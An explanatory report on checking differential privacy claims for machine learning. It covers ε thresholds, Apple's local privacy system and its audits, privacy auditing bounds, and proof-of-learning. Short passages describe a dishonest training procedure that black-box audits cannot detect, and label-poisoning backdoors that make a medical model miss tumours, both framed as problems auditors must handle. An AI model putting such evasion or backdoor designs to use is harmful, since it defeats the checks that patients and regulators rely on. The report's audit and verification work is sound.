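Ponomareva and colleagues propose three tiers of guarantee. They call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for many applications. Above 10, they do not consider the guarantee alone sufficient evidence that the data are anonymous. The tiers assume that the unit of privacy is a person, or that each person contributes at most one example. The hospital group's claim therefore belongs in the middle tier if each patient has one record, and in the weakest tier if each has ten.

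Critics would set a much lower limit on ε. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 22,026. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) argues that the formal guarantee weakens as ε grows, and that some applications have used values above 50 while still describing their data as protected. Any protection that remains comes from the noise and must be measured afterwards, although the main attraction of a formal guarantee was that it made such measurements unnecessary.

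In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 experts to score similar statements anonymously over three rounds. The panel agreed that ε does not adequately measure disclosure risk unless it is close to 0. This is limited support because the experts were asked about synthetic datasets, not trained models. The organisers also recruited the panel mainly through one journal's editorial board and one conference's committee, and Domingo-Ferrer is a coauthor of both papers.

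Defenders of larger ε values cite experiments. Ponomareva and colleagues describe one in which training with ε = 320 made extracting training text from a language model 15 times less successful, and another in which even ε = 10⁹ significantly reduced memorisation. They explain that the definition assumes an observer who knows all the other records and only has to answer one yes-or-no question. Someone trying to reconstruct an entire scan usually has to find out much more while knowing much less about the other records. Real observers also rarely see the intermediate updates that the usual proof treats as public.

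But these measurements cover only the attacks that people have tried, and someone may find a better one. When researchers gave an observer the knowledge that the definition assumes, the observer did almost as well as ε allows. Ponomareva and colleagues also mention evidence that ordinary techniques against overfitting, such as dropout, can protect about as well as differential privacy with a large ε. So the measured benefit may be real but have little to do with the formal guarantee. If the regulator accepts ε = 20 per patient because tests found little leakage, it is relying on the tests rather than the guarantee.

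Such tests are also useful when ε is small. VaultGemma's developers took about a million samples of training text, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. This result is helpful evidence about repeated documents, for which the formal guarantee is weaker than ε = 2.

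### Guarantees for single answers

A model with a huge ε, or no ε guarantee at all, may still give some answers that do not depend on any one patient. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove this for individual answers. An answer is certified if adding or removing up to k training records could not have changed it. If a patient contributed ten scans, a diagnosis certified at k = 10 would have been the same without them.

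Retraining on every possible dataset would be impossible, so the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. It clips every entry of each example's gradient and calculates, at every step, how far the worst possible choice of k records could move the limits apart. The final limits contain all the weights that training could have produced. The method then runs a scan through the network using these ranges instead of fixed weights. If the diagnosis is the same across the ranges, the method certifies it.

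Wicker and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They treated the original training data as public and certified only the later training on 7,754 images of a new type of abnormality. For small k, well over 90 percent of the test scans received a certificate. Stricter clipping produced more certificates but lower accuracy, which ranged from about 60 to 86 percent on the new type. One certified run takes two to four times as long as normal training, and certifying for several values of k requires several runs.

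The certificates protect the model's answers but not its weights, so they would help the hospital group only if it kept the model on its own server. Whether an answer gets a certificate can also depend on the patients' records, so certificates alone do not make the whole service differentially private. Wicker and colleagues obtain that guarantee by adding noise to the answers, and they use the certificates to reduce the amount of noise. On the retina scans, this preserved high accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method allowed.

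### NIST's pyramid as a checklist

In the final version of their guidelines, Near and Darais and two colleagues at NIST arrange the factors that an evaluator should consider in a pyramid. The strength of the guarantee is at the top, the algorithm and its effects are in the middle, and trust, security and data collection are at the base. Each level depends on the ones below it, so a good ε at the top is worth little if the base is weak. For the hospital group, working from the top down, a regulator could check the following:

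1. Privacy parameters. The group still has to state its δ. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest δ = 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 patients this gives about 0.00004.

2. Unit of privacy. The regulator needs to know whether the unit is a scan or a patient, the largest number of scans from any one patient, and whether the definition removes records or replaces them.

3. Algorithm and implementation. The group should name its accounting method, describe how its code forms the batches and say whether ε includes the search for good settings. Publishing the code, as Ponomareva and colleagues recommend where possible, would let outsiders look for a mismatch.

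4. Accuracy and bias. The regulator should test the model on patients with rare conditions as well as on the average patient. NIST's Gary Howarth says that there is "no simple answer" for how to balance privacy with usefulness.

5. Trust. The group sees all the raw records, and its guarantee assumes that it runs the algorithm correctly. In the alternative, local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before any data leave it, so patients would not have to trust the group in this way.

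6. Security and data collection. The regulator should find out who can open the original scans, how long the group keeps them and whether it needed to collect all of them, since ε covers none of this.

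## What happened when outsiders checked published privacy claims?

A regulator who uses NIST's checklist still gets most of the answers from the developer. In Apple's case, outsiders checked such answers themselves. Apple was collecting data from phones and computers, not training a model, but the same disagreements could arise over the hospital group's ε = 2.

In June 2016, Apple announced that it would study how people used their devices "without compromising individual privacy", as Digital Trends quoted the company. It chose local differential privacy, which adds noise on each device, so it was promising to protect users even from Apple. The first four uses were new words, emoji, links into apps and lookup hints in the Notes app. Apple did not say which values of ε it used or how much total privacy loss it allowed.

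### What the software allowed

In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found the ε values by reverse-engineering the software. Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, within the range researchers commonly use.

The problem was the number of reports each device could send. The software kept an allowance for each type of data and topped it up every day. A Mac could send two new words a day at ε = 2 each, plus one emoji, one lookup hint and ten app links at ε = 1 each, for a daily total of 4 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 16. In practice the limit on Macs was 6, because the app links did not seem to work yet. On iPhones it was 14, because their older settings allowed only one new word a day.

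Unused allowances carried over, so after 20 days without emoji a device could send up to 20 emoji reports in two days. The software also set no lifetime limit for each device. Over a year, a privacy-loss bound of 16 a day adds up to 5,840, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee.

Apple could change these settings without telling anyone. The daily number of new words doubled between two minor versions of macOS. A test version of iOS 11 raised the total daily ε by at least 29. Of that increase, 19 came from allowing up to ten emoji reports a day at ε = 2 instead of one at ε = 1, and 10 came from new reports about websites.

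Tang and colleagues also found safeguards. The code rejected any ε above 2 for a single report, and ordinary users could not easily alter the settings. For emoji and new words, they confirmed that the software used the ε in its settings files. But they could not easily confirm that the rest of the algorithm was correct, because they had only the compiled program.

### What Apple disputed

Apple objected that the researchers had added up the ε values of different types of data as if Apple could link them, according to 9to5Mac, which drew on a report in Wired. Apple said that it did not combine the types or build profiles of individuals over time, and that it discarded identifying details such as IP addresses. The researchers replied that users would have to trust Apple to follow these practices, while differential privacy was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

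These objections were about who can link the reports. They did not dispute the ε of each report, the daily top-up or the missing lifetime limit. Adding up the losses gives a valid limit for an observer who knows which reports came from the same person. The sum may greatly overstate the risk from an observer who doesn't know, and Tang and colleagues left measuring the overstatement to future work. Apple's defence is a good one against an outsider who later sees the separated records. But Apple removes the links only after the reports reach its server, so protection against Apple itself depends on Apple removing them as promised.

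Some of the criticism overstated the risk. Frank McSherry, a coauthor of the 2006 definition, imagined a user of Apple's Health app with a condition that affects one person in a million. An ε of 14 multiplies the odds by up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so Apple's analysts could be about 50 percent sure of the condition after one day and almost certain after two. The arithmetic is right, but the 14 covered four types of data that did not include health. In the macOS settings that Tang and colleagues examined, health data had its own allowance of two reports a week at ε = 1. At that rate, the analysts would need at least seven weeks to be about 50 percent sure, though they could eventually reach that point because the allowance had no total limit.

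In December 2017, Apple published *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, which defines the unit of privacy as a single event, such as typing one emoji, and gives ε = 4 for emoji. Tang and colleagues had seen a value of 2 in the iOS 11 test version, but the noise may well be the same in both. The device encodes an emoji as a row of 1,024 bits containing a single 1, then flips each bit with a small probability. Two different emoji differ in two positions, so an ε of 2 at each position gives 4 for the whole emoji. A reader without the formula could easily have concluded that Apple had weakened its protection.

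Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3* concluded that Apple's system protected users well in practice, and that even malicious employees could learn little about any one person. But Apple's account did not refute the finding that privacy loss, as measured by ε, had no long-run limit. Access Now argued that because Apple advertised differential privacy, Apple should be accurate about what the system did.

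In *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, Paul Francis sided with Apple on the substance and blamed academics for overselling the theory. His group had collected statistics from over 13,000 users at ε = 1 and thought it could have gathered far more without being able to identify anyone. He is right that a high ε shows only that data might be unsafe, but evidence that the data is safe must then come from Apple's other practices.

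Google, by contrast, published a paper on the system in its Chrome browser before using it, and released the code. Access Now read the code and counted 135 types of report, with an ε of 2.04 or 3.15 each and permanent limits on repeated reports of the same value. Google's openness also made a flaw much easier to find. When a website showed a banner and the user dismissed it, Chrome reported the site twice, under two separate limits. Apple's single allowance for each category of data handled related reports better.

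### The 2026 audit

Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, later ran nearly all the active mechanisms in two more recent versions of macOS, Sonoma and the newer Sequoia, to check whether they met Apple's promised guarantees. Five of the nine mechanisms they audited did not. These violations affected 87 percent of data collection in Sonoma and 68 percent in Sequoia.

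One cause of failure was that proofs usually treat noise as having unlimited precision, while computers round it. Every mechanism that relied on this kind of rounded noise failed to meet its advertised guarantee.

Other violations came from the settings. Some of the data went through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets servers add up many people's records without seeing any single one. In some configurations, Apple had switched off the noise the device was supposed to add before aggregation, so anyone with access to the logs could see the records before they were aggregated. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes this as uploading data without any differential privacy protection. Secure aggregation may still hide a single record from the servers, but Apple advertised a different protection.

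The same paper cites both Apple studies as a reason to verify private training, and the hospital group could face similar problems. If it retrains every year at ε = 2, it renews its privacy budget each time, much as Apple did. If it promises never to compare successive versions of the model, patients have to trust it to keep that promise. Its code could also contain a rounding error or a disabled noise setting without changing the stated ε.

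The hospital group is harder to check than Apple in one respect. Apple installs its software on customers' machines, where researchers can take it apart, but the hospital group trains on its own servers, so outsiders usually get no more than the finished weights.

### InstaHide and the missing definition

Apple and its critics could argue about definite numbers, but the two sides in the dispute over InstaHide could not. Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed InstaHide in 2020 to let hospitals and others train on disguised images, each a mixture of several pictures with a random mask applied. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered recognisable versions of the original images from the disguised ones.

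InstaHide had no formal definition of privacy, so nobody could say exactly what the recovery had disproved. A defender could argue that a blurred copy was not a real breach, or that a larger dataset would have been safe. Carlini and colleagues had to write definitions themselves. They then proved that methods that disguise their inputs face fundamental barriers to achieving privacy based on indistinguishability, the idea behind differential privacy, but InstaHide had never promised that kind of privacy. A definition would not have made the method safe, but with one, critics would have known what they had to refute, and users would have known what they were being offered.

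### Expose your epsilons

*Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose your Epsilons!* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) proposed making such claims public and comparable. In 2016, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan had interviewed 11 people at seven organisations, the only users of differential privacy they knew of, and found no agreement on how to choose ε. One organisation had a total budget of 0.1, while another was considering 1, 2 or 4 over a year. Some ran simulations, one started from an earlier system's value, and one interviewee called the choice arbitrary.

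They proposed to fix this with a public "Epsilon Registry" containing seven items for each dataset. The table applies these items to Apple's early system, as Tang and colleagues found it, and to the hospital group.

| Registry item | Apple, 2016–17 | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Paths by which information can leak | Reports sent to Apple | Released weights |
| Unit of privacy | One event, such as an emoji | One record |
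| ε per unit | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Loss per person over time | Up to 16 a day | 2 for each retraining, if each patient has one record |
| Total loss at which use of the data stops | None | Not stated |
| Variant of the definition | Local, with ε only | ε and δ, but δ is missing |
| Reasons for these choices | Not published at first | Not stated |

The next two rows make Apple's guarantee look less reassuring than the unit and the ε per unit do on their own. Dwork and colleagues warned of "privacy theatre", in which a company uses differential privacy so weakly that it protects almost nobody, and they said experts could use a registry to expose the resetting of privacy budgets.

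They did not expect companies to volunteer this information, so they called for a law requiring disclosure. Today's registries are voluntary. OpenDP, a project at Harvard, runs one that credits the 2019 proposal. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, includes projects in its main list only if they have published their parameters and unit of privacy. Organisations that merely mention differential privacy appear at the end.

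In September 2025, NIST published a draft plan for a registry of its own, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025). According to the plan, engineers already use informal blogs and spreadsheets as benchmarks for their designs. The moderated registry is intended to let regulators compare new systems with existing ones. Such comparisons would expose gaps like the hospital group's missing δ, but they are a less reliable guide to how large ε should be. If early users chose their values of ε arbitrarily and later users copied them, a common value may be no safer than an unusual one.

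### What belongs on a label

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, asked 12 experts what a label for differential privacy should contain, much as a food label lists nutrients. Their answers fell into nine categories:

1. The privacy parameters, such as ε and δ.
2. The unit of privacy.
3. The accuracy or usefulness of the results.
4. The mechanism, meaning the type of algorithm that adds the noise.
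5. The algorithm's settings, such as the clipping limit and batch size.
6. The deployment model, for example whether noise is added on each device or centrally.
7. Results of practical privacy tests.
8. An explanation of what the guarantee means, for example as limits on an attacker's error rates.
9. Other details, including the software used and how anyone checked it.

Seven of the experts said people often overlook the unit of privacy. One expected a label to force companies that advertise per-user protection to admit that their protection is per-device. Dibia and colleagues also describe a data release with a confusing statement about the unit. Even specialists thought the guarantee was weaker than it was until the team that released the data clarified the statement.

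The experts disagreed about how much the label should include. One thought clipping limits help readers judge the results, while another found them redundant once the label gives the overall guarantee. Some worried that readers would compare the numbers without context, or that companies would use the accuracy figures to justify weaker privacy. The study was small and aimed at technical readers, and it collected opinions about a label without testing whether one helps people make better decisions.

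For the hospital group, a complete label would turn "ε = 2" into a precise claim. The regulator could compare it with the claims made for other medical models and notice if next year's version used less noise. A precise public statement also exposes the group to legal action if it doesn't do what it stated. Dwork and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies prefer vague statements.

Most of the label would still be the group's own description of its work. Only the practical tests and the details of how someone checked the software bear directly on whether the system does what the group says, and the group may have supplied those too. Publishing the code would help, although *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) found subtle errors even in libraries written for differential privacy. The regulator would also need evidence that the group ran the published code on the records it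 described. Apple published its algorithms and an ε for emoji years before the 2026 audit, but researchers had to run the software to discover that some of the noise was switched off.

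## Can testing a finished model confirm a guarantee about its training?

A privacy audit tests a claim such as ε = 2 by experiment, so the regulator does not have to rely on the hospital group's description of its own work. In the basic version, the auditor trains many models with and without a chosen record, then tries to tell from each model whether it was trained on that record. The definition of differential privacy limits how well anyone can do this. If the auditor does better than ε = 2 allows, the claim is false. If not, the claim may be true, or the auditor's method may be too weak to detect a violation.

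### From guesses to a lower bound

Rearranging the definition's limit on a guesser's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the answer "not used" and keeps the larger of the two bounds.

The auditor usually bases the guess on a score, such as how well the model fits the chosen record, and answers "used" if the score is above a threshold.

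The auditor can only estimate the TPR and FPR. If a guesser answers "used" only once and is correct, its observed FPR is zero, which would give an absurd, infinite ε. Auditors therefore use cautious limits, a lower one for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR.

Suppose a guesser is right in all of 1,000 runs with the record and all of 1,000 runs without it. If the real FPR were p, the chance of no false positives would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent at p ≈ 0.003. So with 95 percent confidence the FPR is at most 0.3 percent, and by the same calculation the TPR is at least 99.7 percent. With a negligible δ, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8. Each limit can fail 5 percent of the time, so requiring 95 percent confidence in both together lowers the bound to about 5.6.

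With n runs of each kind, the largest ε this method can show is about ln(n/3). Even perfect guessing in 2,000 runs, 1,000 of each kind, therefore cannot distinguish ε = 6 from no privacy at all, and showing ε = 8 takes about 9,000 runs of each kind. If the hospital group's training takes a day, 2,000 runs one after another would take five and a half years.

Some auditors get past this limit by assuming that the guesser's errors follow the pattern that Gaussian (bell-curve) noise produces. The two error rates then determine the whole curve of possible errors, and the same 2,000 perfect guesses show an ε of about 38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) used this approach to show ε > 35 for code that clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The assumption suits DP-SGD but may not hold for every procedure that a developer calls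 by that name.

The choice of threshold can also distort the result. Many auditors try several thresholds on the same scores and report the highest bound, which is partly due to chance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated audits of a procedure whose real privacy loss they knew. When they chose thresholds this way, up to 19 percent of the audits gave a bound above the true value, although the stated confidence level allowed only 5 percent. A regulator using such a test could therefore accuse an honest developer.

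When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated published audits with valid methods, the bounds fell by between 5 and 93 percent. The largest drop was for a model with a claimed ε of 1, where the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. They acknowledge that some of the drop occurs because the valid methods are overcautious.

### A published claim that failed

*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) presented a variant of DP-SGD that reached 98.7 percent accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.07, whereas Abadi and colleagues had reached 95 percent at ε = 2. Stevens and Ngong's co-authors included Joseph Near and David Darais, who later wrote the draft NIST guidelines.

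In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the published code in a slightly different setting, with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. They trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. Their guesser classified the extra image as used for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. The ratio is about 28, whereas ε = 0.21 allows about 1.23.

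After allowing for chance, they put the TPR at 4.491 percent or more and the FPR at 0.274 percent or less. The formula gives ε > 2.79, over 13 times the claimed value, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They had avoided the threshold problem by choosing the image and the threshold with separate models, which they then discarded.

The cause was a programming error that made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The developers accepted the finding, and correcting the noise made the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They calculated that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence. But these were tiny models, and the developers had published their code.

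### Auditing in a single run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that avoids repeated training. The auditor prepares many test records, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After a single run, the auditor uses the model to guess which canaries were included and may skip the doubtful ones.

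If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 2, this is the insurer's limit of 88 percent. The guesses are not independent, because they all depend on one model, but Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses can be treated as if the guesses were independent. If the auditor got 900 of 1,000 guesses right, it could reject the hospital group's claim that ε = 2 with 95 percent confidence.

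In a test on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries, the method gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78 to 76 percent at ε = 8. These were white-box audits, in which the auditor sees every intermediate update and can insert artificial gradients. Black-box audits, in which the auditor supplies data and sees only the finished model or its answers, gave much weaker bounds. Those bounds weakened further as the amount of ordinary training data grew. *UniAud* (2025) warns that black-box audits that use a single training run may understate the real risk.

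A 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri gets a stronger lower bound on ε from the same guesses by using the whole curve of possible error rates. When Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced the method, the bound was 1.44 for a claimed ε of 2 and 5.18 for a claimed ε of 8. With valid statistics, these fell to 1.06 and 4.39. The corrected bound for a claimed ε of 4 was 2.13, so if the hospital group claimed ε = 2 but its real ε was 4, this audit would only just detect the discrepancy.

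*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the tightest result so far. Earlier methods turn each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess and discard the rest of the information. The new method compares the full distributions of scores for included and excluded canaries, treating both as bell curves. At a claimed ε of 8, it gave a lower bound of 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for the 2025 and 2023 methods in the same experiment. The bound's confidence level depends on the scores following bell curves, which they did closely in the tests.

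Auditors who see only the finished model can also get close to the claimed value, but they need many runs and favourable conditions. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the initial weights to make leaks easier to see and retrained only a network's last layer. Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced this work with 500 models of each kind and got a corrected bound of 8.06 for a claimed ε of 10, but only 0.16 for a claimed ε of 1.

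*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no audit of DP-SGD is yet efficient, end-to-end and tight at once. "End-to-end" means testing the system without drastic modifications. The 2026 method is efficient and fairly tight, but it still inserts artificial gradients into training.

Some of what one-run audits miss will stay out of reach even with better guessers. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove this with three deliberately terrible procedures:

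- One publishes a single randomly chosen record. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, so over many guesses it does barely better than chance.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise outputs nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
- The last combines all the records, each a 0 or a 1, into a single bit that depends on every one of them. Someone who knows all the other records can work out the missing one, but the auditor has randomised them all and cannot.

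None of the three has a finite ε when δ = 0, yet a one-run audit finds almost nothing wrong with them. The last problem, interference between records, matters most for DP-SGD because every update sums many records' gradients. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also examines when one-run audits are feasible, by treating each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel.

### Why passing an audit is not proof

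An audit that fails to refute a privacy guarantee does not confirm it. The 95 percent is the confidence that the real ε is at least as large as the reported bound, so a reported bound of 1.06 is compatible with a real ε of 2 or 20, or with no privacy at all. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about their mislabelled digit. If it had revealed nothing, "the failure would not have confirmed the model's privacy", because the guarantee covers every possible record. Annamalai and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that an auditor's failure to refute a guarantee can assure programmers and clients, at some level of confidence, that the code satisfies it.

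Repeating the training helps only up to a point. Keinan and colleagues note that the traditional audit approaches the real ε with the right pair of datasets and enough runs. But the auditor does not know the right pair and may need a very large number of runs. To be 95 percent confident that a procedure publishes the patients' files in fewer than one run out of 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 runs without such a failure, and the result would apply only to the datasets tested. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved general lower bounds on the number of sample models an auditor needs, and Haghifam and colleagues (2025) added further results on the difficulty of the task.

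These limits concern the number of runs. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove that against a dishonest developer no feasible number of runs is enough. Their theorem can be stated as follows:

*If secure digital signatures exist, then for every differentially private training procedure there is another procedure that violates differential privacy arbitrarily badly, yet no black-box audit can tell the two apart.*

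A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A signature scheme is secure if nobody without the secret key can forge a signature in a feasible computing time, even after seeing many genuine ones. Software updates and secure websites depend on the assumption that signatures are secure, which cryptographers widely accept.

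The auditor in the theorem can send the developer datasets of its own choice, receive the trained models and run any feasible test on them, yet its chance of noticing a difference is negligible. The regulator could therefore commission thousands of test runs from the hospital group, find every result consistent with ε = 2, and still have no assurance that the procedure is private. The paper also proves a version for an auditor who only sends queries to a finished model.

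The theorem is not evidence that such procedures are common. It applies only when the developer sets out to deceive and the auditor can examine only inputs and outputs. The paper proposes making the developer prove that it followed the procedure during training, using a method that can take less work to check than the training itself.

### What more access reveals

An audit takes less work and reveals more when the auditor has access to the code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers. It fixes the outputs of the noise-adding steps, so everything that depends only on those outputs should come out the same. Any difference means private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it. It also measures how far one record moves the input to each noise-adding step and compares this with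 the limit the programmer declared. It found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. Unlike a black-box audit, it also shows which part of the program is at fault.

The finished weights cannot confirm ε, but they can help uncover certain hidden behaviours. Suppose a supplier of medical records mislabels scans that meet some secret condition, so that the hospital group's model misses the tumours in them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a condition installed only through such labels can be reconstructed. If the model can learn the condition from a certain number of labelled examples, an investigator with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. A condition that is too hard to learn cannot enter the model this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this result.

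To use this result, the investigator needs representative examples of the hidden behaviour, which may be hard to find if the behaviour is rare. The proof also excludes behaviours that someone plants directly in the weights or through the randomness of training. The result therefore helps a regulator against a supplier who can only corrupt labels, but not against a developer who controls the whole training process, as the developer does in the theorem of Bell, Thudi and colleagues.

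### Honest mistakes

Most of the known failures of differential privacy were mistakes, and audits are much better at finding those. A bug is not designed to evade a test, and it tends to affect every record in every run, so its effects are not confined to rare outputs. Agrawal and colleagues introduced three errors modelled on real ones into code with a claimed ε of 8, then ran three generations of one-run audit on it. An audit catches an error if its lower bound on ε exceeds 8.

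| Error | Real ε | 2023 method | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, with the same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the declared sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The 2023 method caught none of the three errors, the 2025 method caught two, and the 2026 method caught all of them. The 2026 method recovered roughly 80 percent of the real ε in these tests, so it would probably still miss a smaller error, such as a bug that raised ε from 8 to 9.

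The hospital group would have to plan such an audit before training, because nobody can add canaries to a finished model. Dorseuil and colleagues mention "zero-run" audits for models that already exist. Some of these compare records from the training data with similar records that the developer held out, so the regulator must know which records were held out. In a planned audit, the regulator should flip the coins itself and keep the results secret until the guesses are in. It would also need evidence that the updates it received came from the run that produced the released model.

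## Can a record of training be checked without repeating the whole run?

A training record contains a run's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the order of the data, the settings and the random seeds. A verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next few steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The regulator could use this kind of replay to check whether the hospital group clipped the gradients and added noise as declared. A full replay would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier needs a way to learn enough from replaying a small part of the run.

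### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. If two companies claim the same model, the one that trained it should be able to produce a record of the run, while a thief who has only the finished weights should not. A developer who spreads training over other people's computers could use the same method to check the work done on them.

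The prover logs the training settings, the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it. It then signs the record and publishes it with a timestamp, which prevents anyone else from copying it and claiming to have been first. The verifier then checks the record in four steps.

1. Check the start. A statistical test compares the initial weights with the random distribution that the prover says it used. The test is sensitive. For a small image classifier, it noticed after seven training steps on average that the weights were no longer random, although the model was still barely better than guessing. A prover that started from somebody else's model must supply a record for that model too.

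2. Choose segments. For each pass through the data, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and picks the few largest moves. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training moves in small steps, while a forger would have to make a large jump somewhere.

3. Replay the chosen segments with the logged data and settings.

4. Compare the results. The verifier accepts a segment if the distance between the recomputed and the logged weights is below a fixed tolerance.

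The tolerance must lie between two distances that the verifier can measure. It must be larger than the largest difference that hardware causes between an honest run and an honest replay, and smaller than the distance between two models that independent parties train on the same data with different initial weights and data orders.

For a classifier trained for 78,000 steps, Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the replayed and original models as a percentage of the distance between two unrelated models. Replaying a single step gave a difference of about 0.1 percent. Repeating the whole run gave a difference of about 96 percent, even with the same initial weights and batches. The verifier therefore has to compare short segments. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has settings that remove some of the randomness. They roughly halved the difference over the whole run, but they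 slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

Jia and colleagues' central claim was that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. A forger working backwards from the finished weights would have to compute at least one gradient for every step and still arrive at initial weights that look random. They also tested several shortcuts, and none worked, but they had no formal proof that every other shortcut would fail.

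### Why the claim did not hold

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published a counterexample in which a forged record passed the check but took less computation to produce than training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), co-written by all seven people who made the original proposal, accepted that the claim was wrong. It reported that the counterexample worked only with lenient settings, which a verifier could tighten. But it also identified more general weaknesses that stricter settings did not remove, and these allowed forgery with far less computation than Zhang and colleagues had suggested.

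Contrary to two earlier assumptions, a tolerance for hardware noise does not exclude all false steps, and checking only the largest moves is not a reliable way to save work. Any tolerance wide enough to accept honest replays also leaves room for false ones, and nobody understands the noise well enough to say how much room is safe. The prover also knows in advance that the verifier will check only the largest moves, so the replayed segments may not be representative of the rest.

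Proof-of-learning also relies on the unproven assumption that having the finished weights does not make it easier to produce a valid record. Many different runs might lead to the same weights, and whether knowing the final weights helps to find such a run is an open problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues knew of no practical forgery that exploited this gap, but they concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

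They saw more promise in making the prover commit to its dataset. Later methods do this, and some also choose segments at random instead of predictably, or require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance.

### From who did the work to which data was used

A regulator has little reason to care how much computing the hospital group used. Proof-of-learning is meant to ensure only that forging a training record takes at least as much computing as training the model. That would not deter a developer who is willing to use twice the computing needed for training to hide illegally obtained data.

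*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers how governments could check that large training runs follow agreed rules. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of the data, settings and intermediate weights. From an authentic transcript, an inspector could determine how much computation went into a model, or whether its training text included code for cyberattacks. To stop developers from presenting the record of a different run, Shavit proposes that the chips occasionally save a hash of the weights held in their memory. The developer would then have to supply a transcript that accounts for each hash.

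Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "proof of training data" as a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a stated dataset produced the weights. The protocol must withstand any prover with a feasible amount of computing power, and it must be infeasible to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights. By their own account, their methods do not provably meet this definition. But two of their tests need little enough computation to be applied to every segment of a run, whereas replay is practical for only a few.

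The first test uses the fact that a language model is briefly better at predicting text that it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest record, this score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then slowly declines. Checkpoints that the prover made up do not show this pattern. Choi and colleagues found the jump in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in larger models of up to a billion parameters, where it was clearer. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

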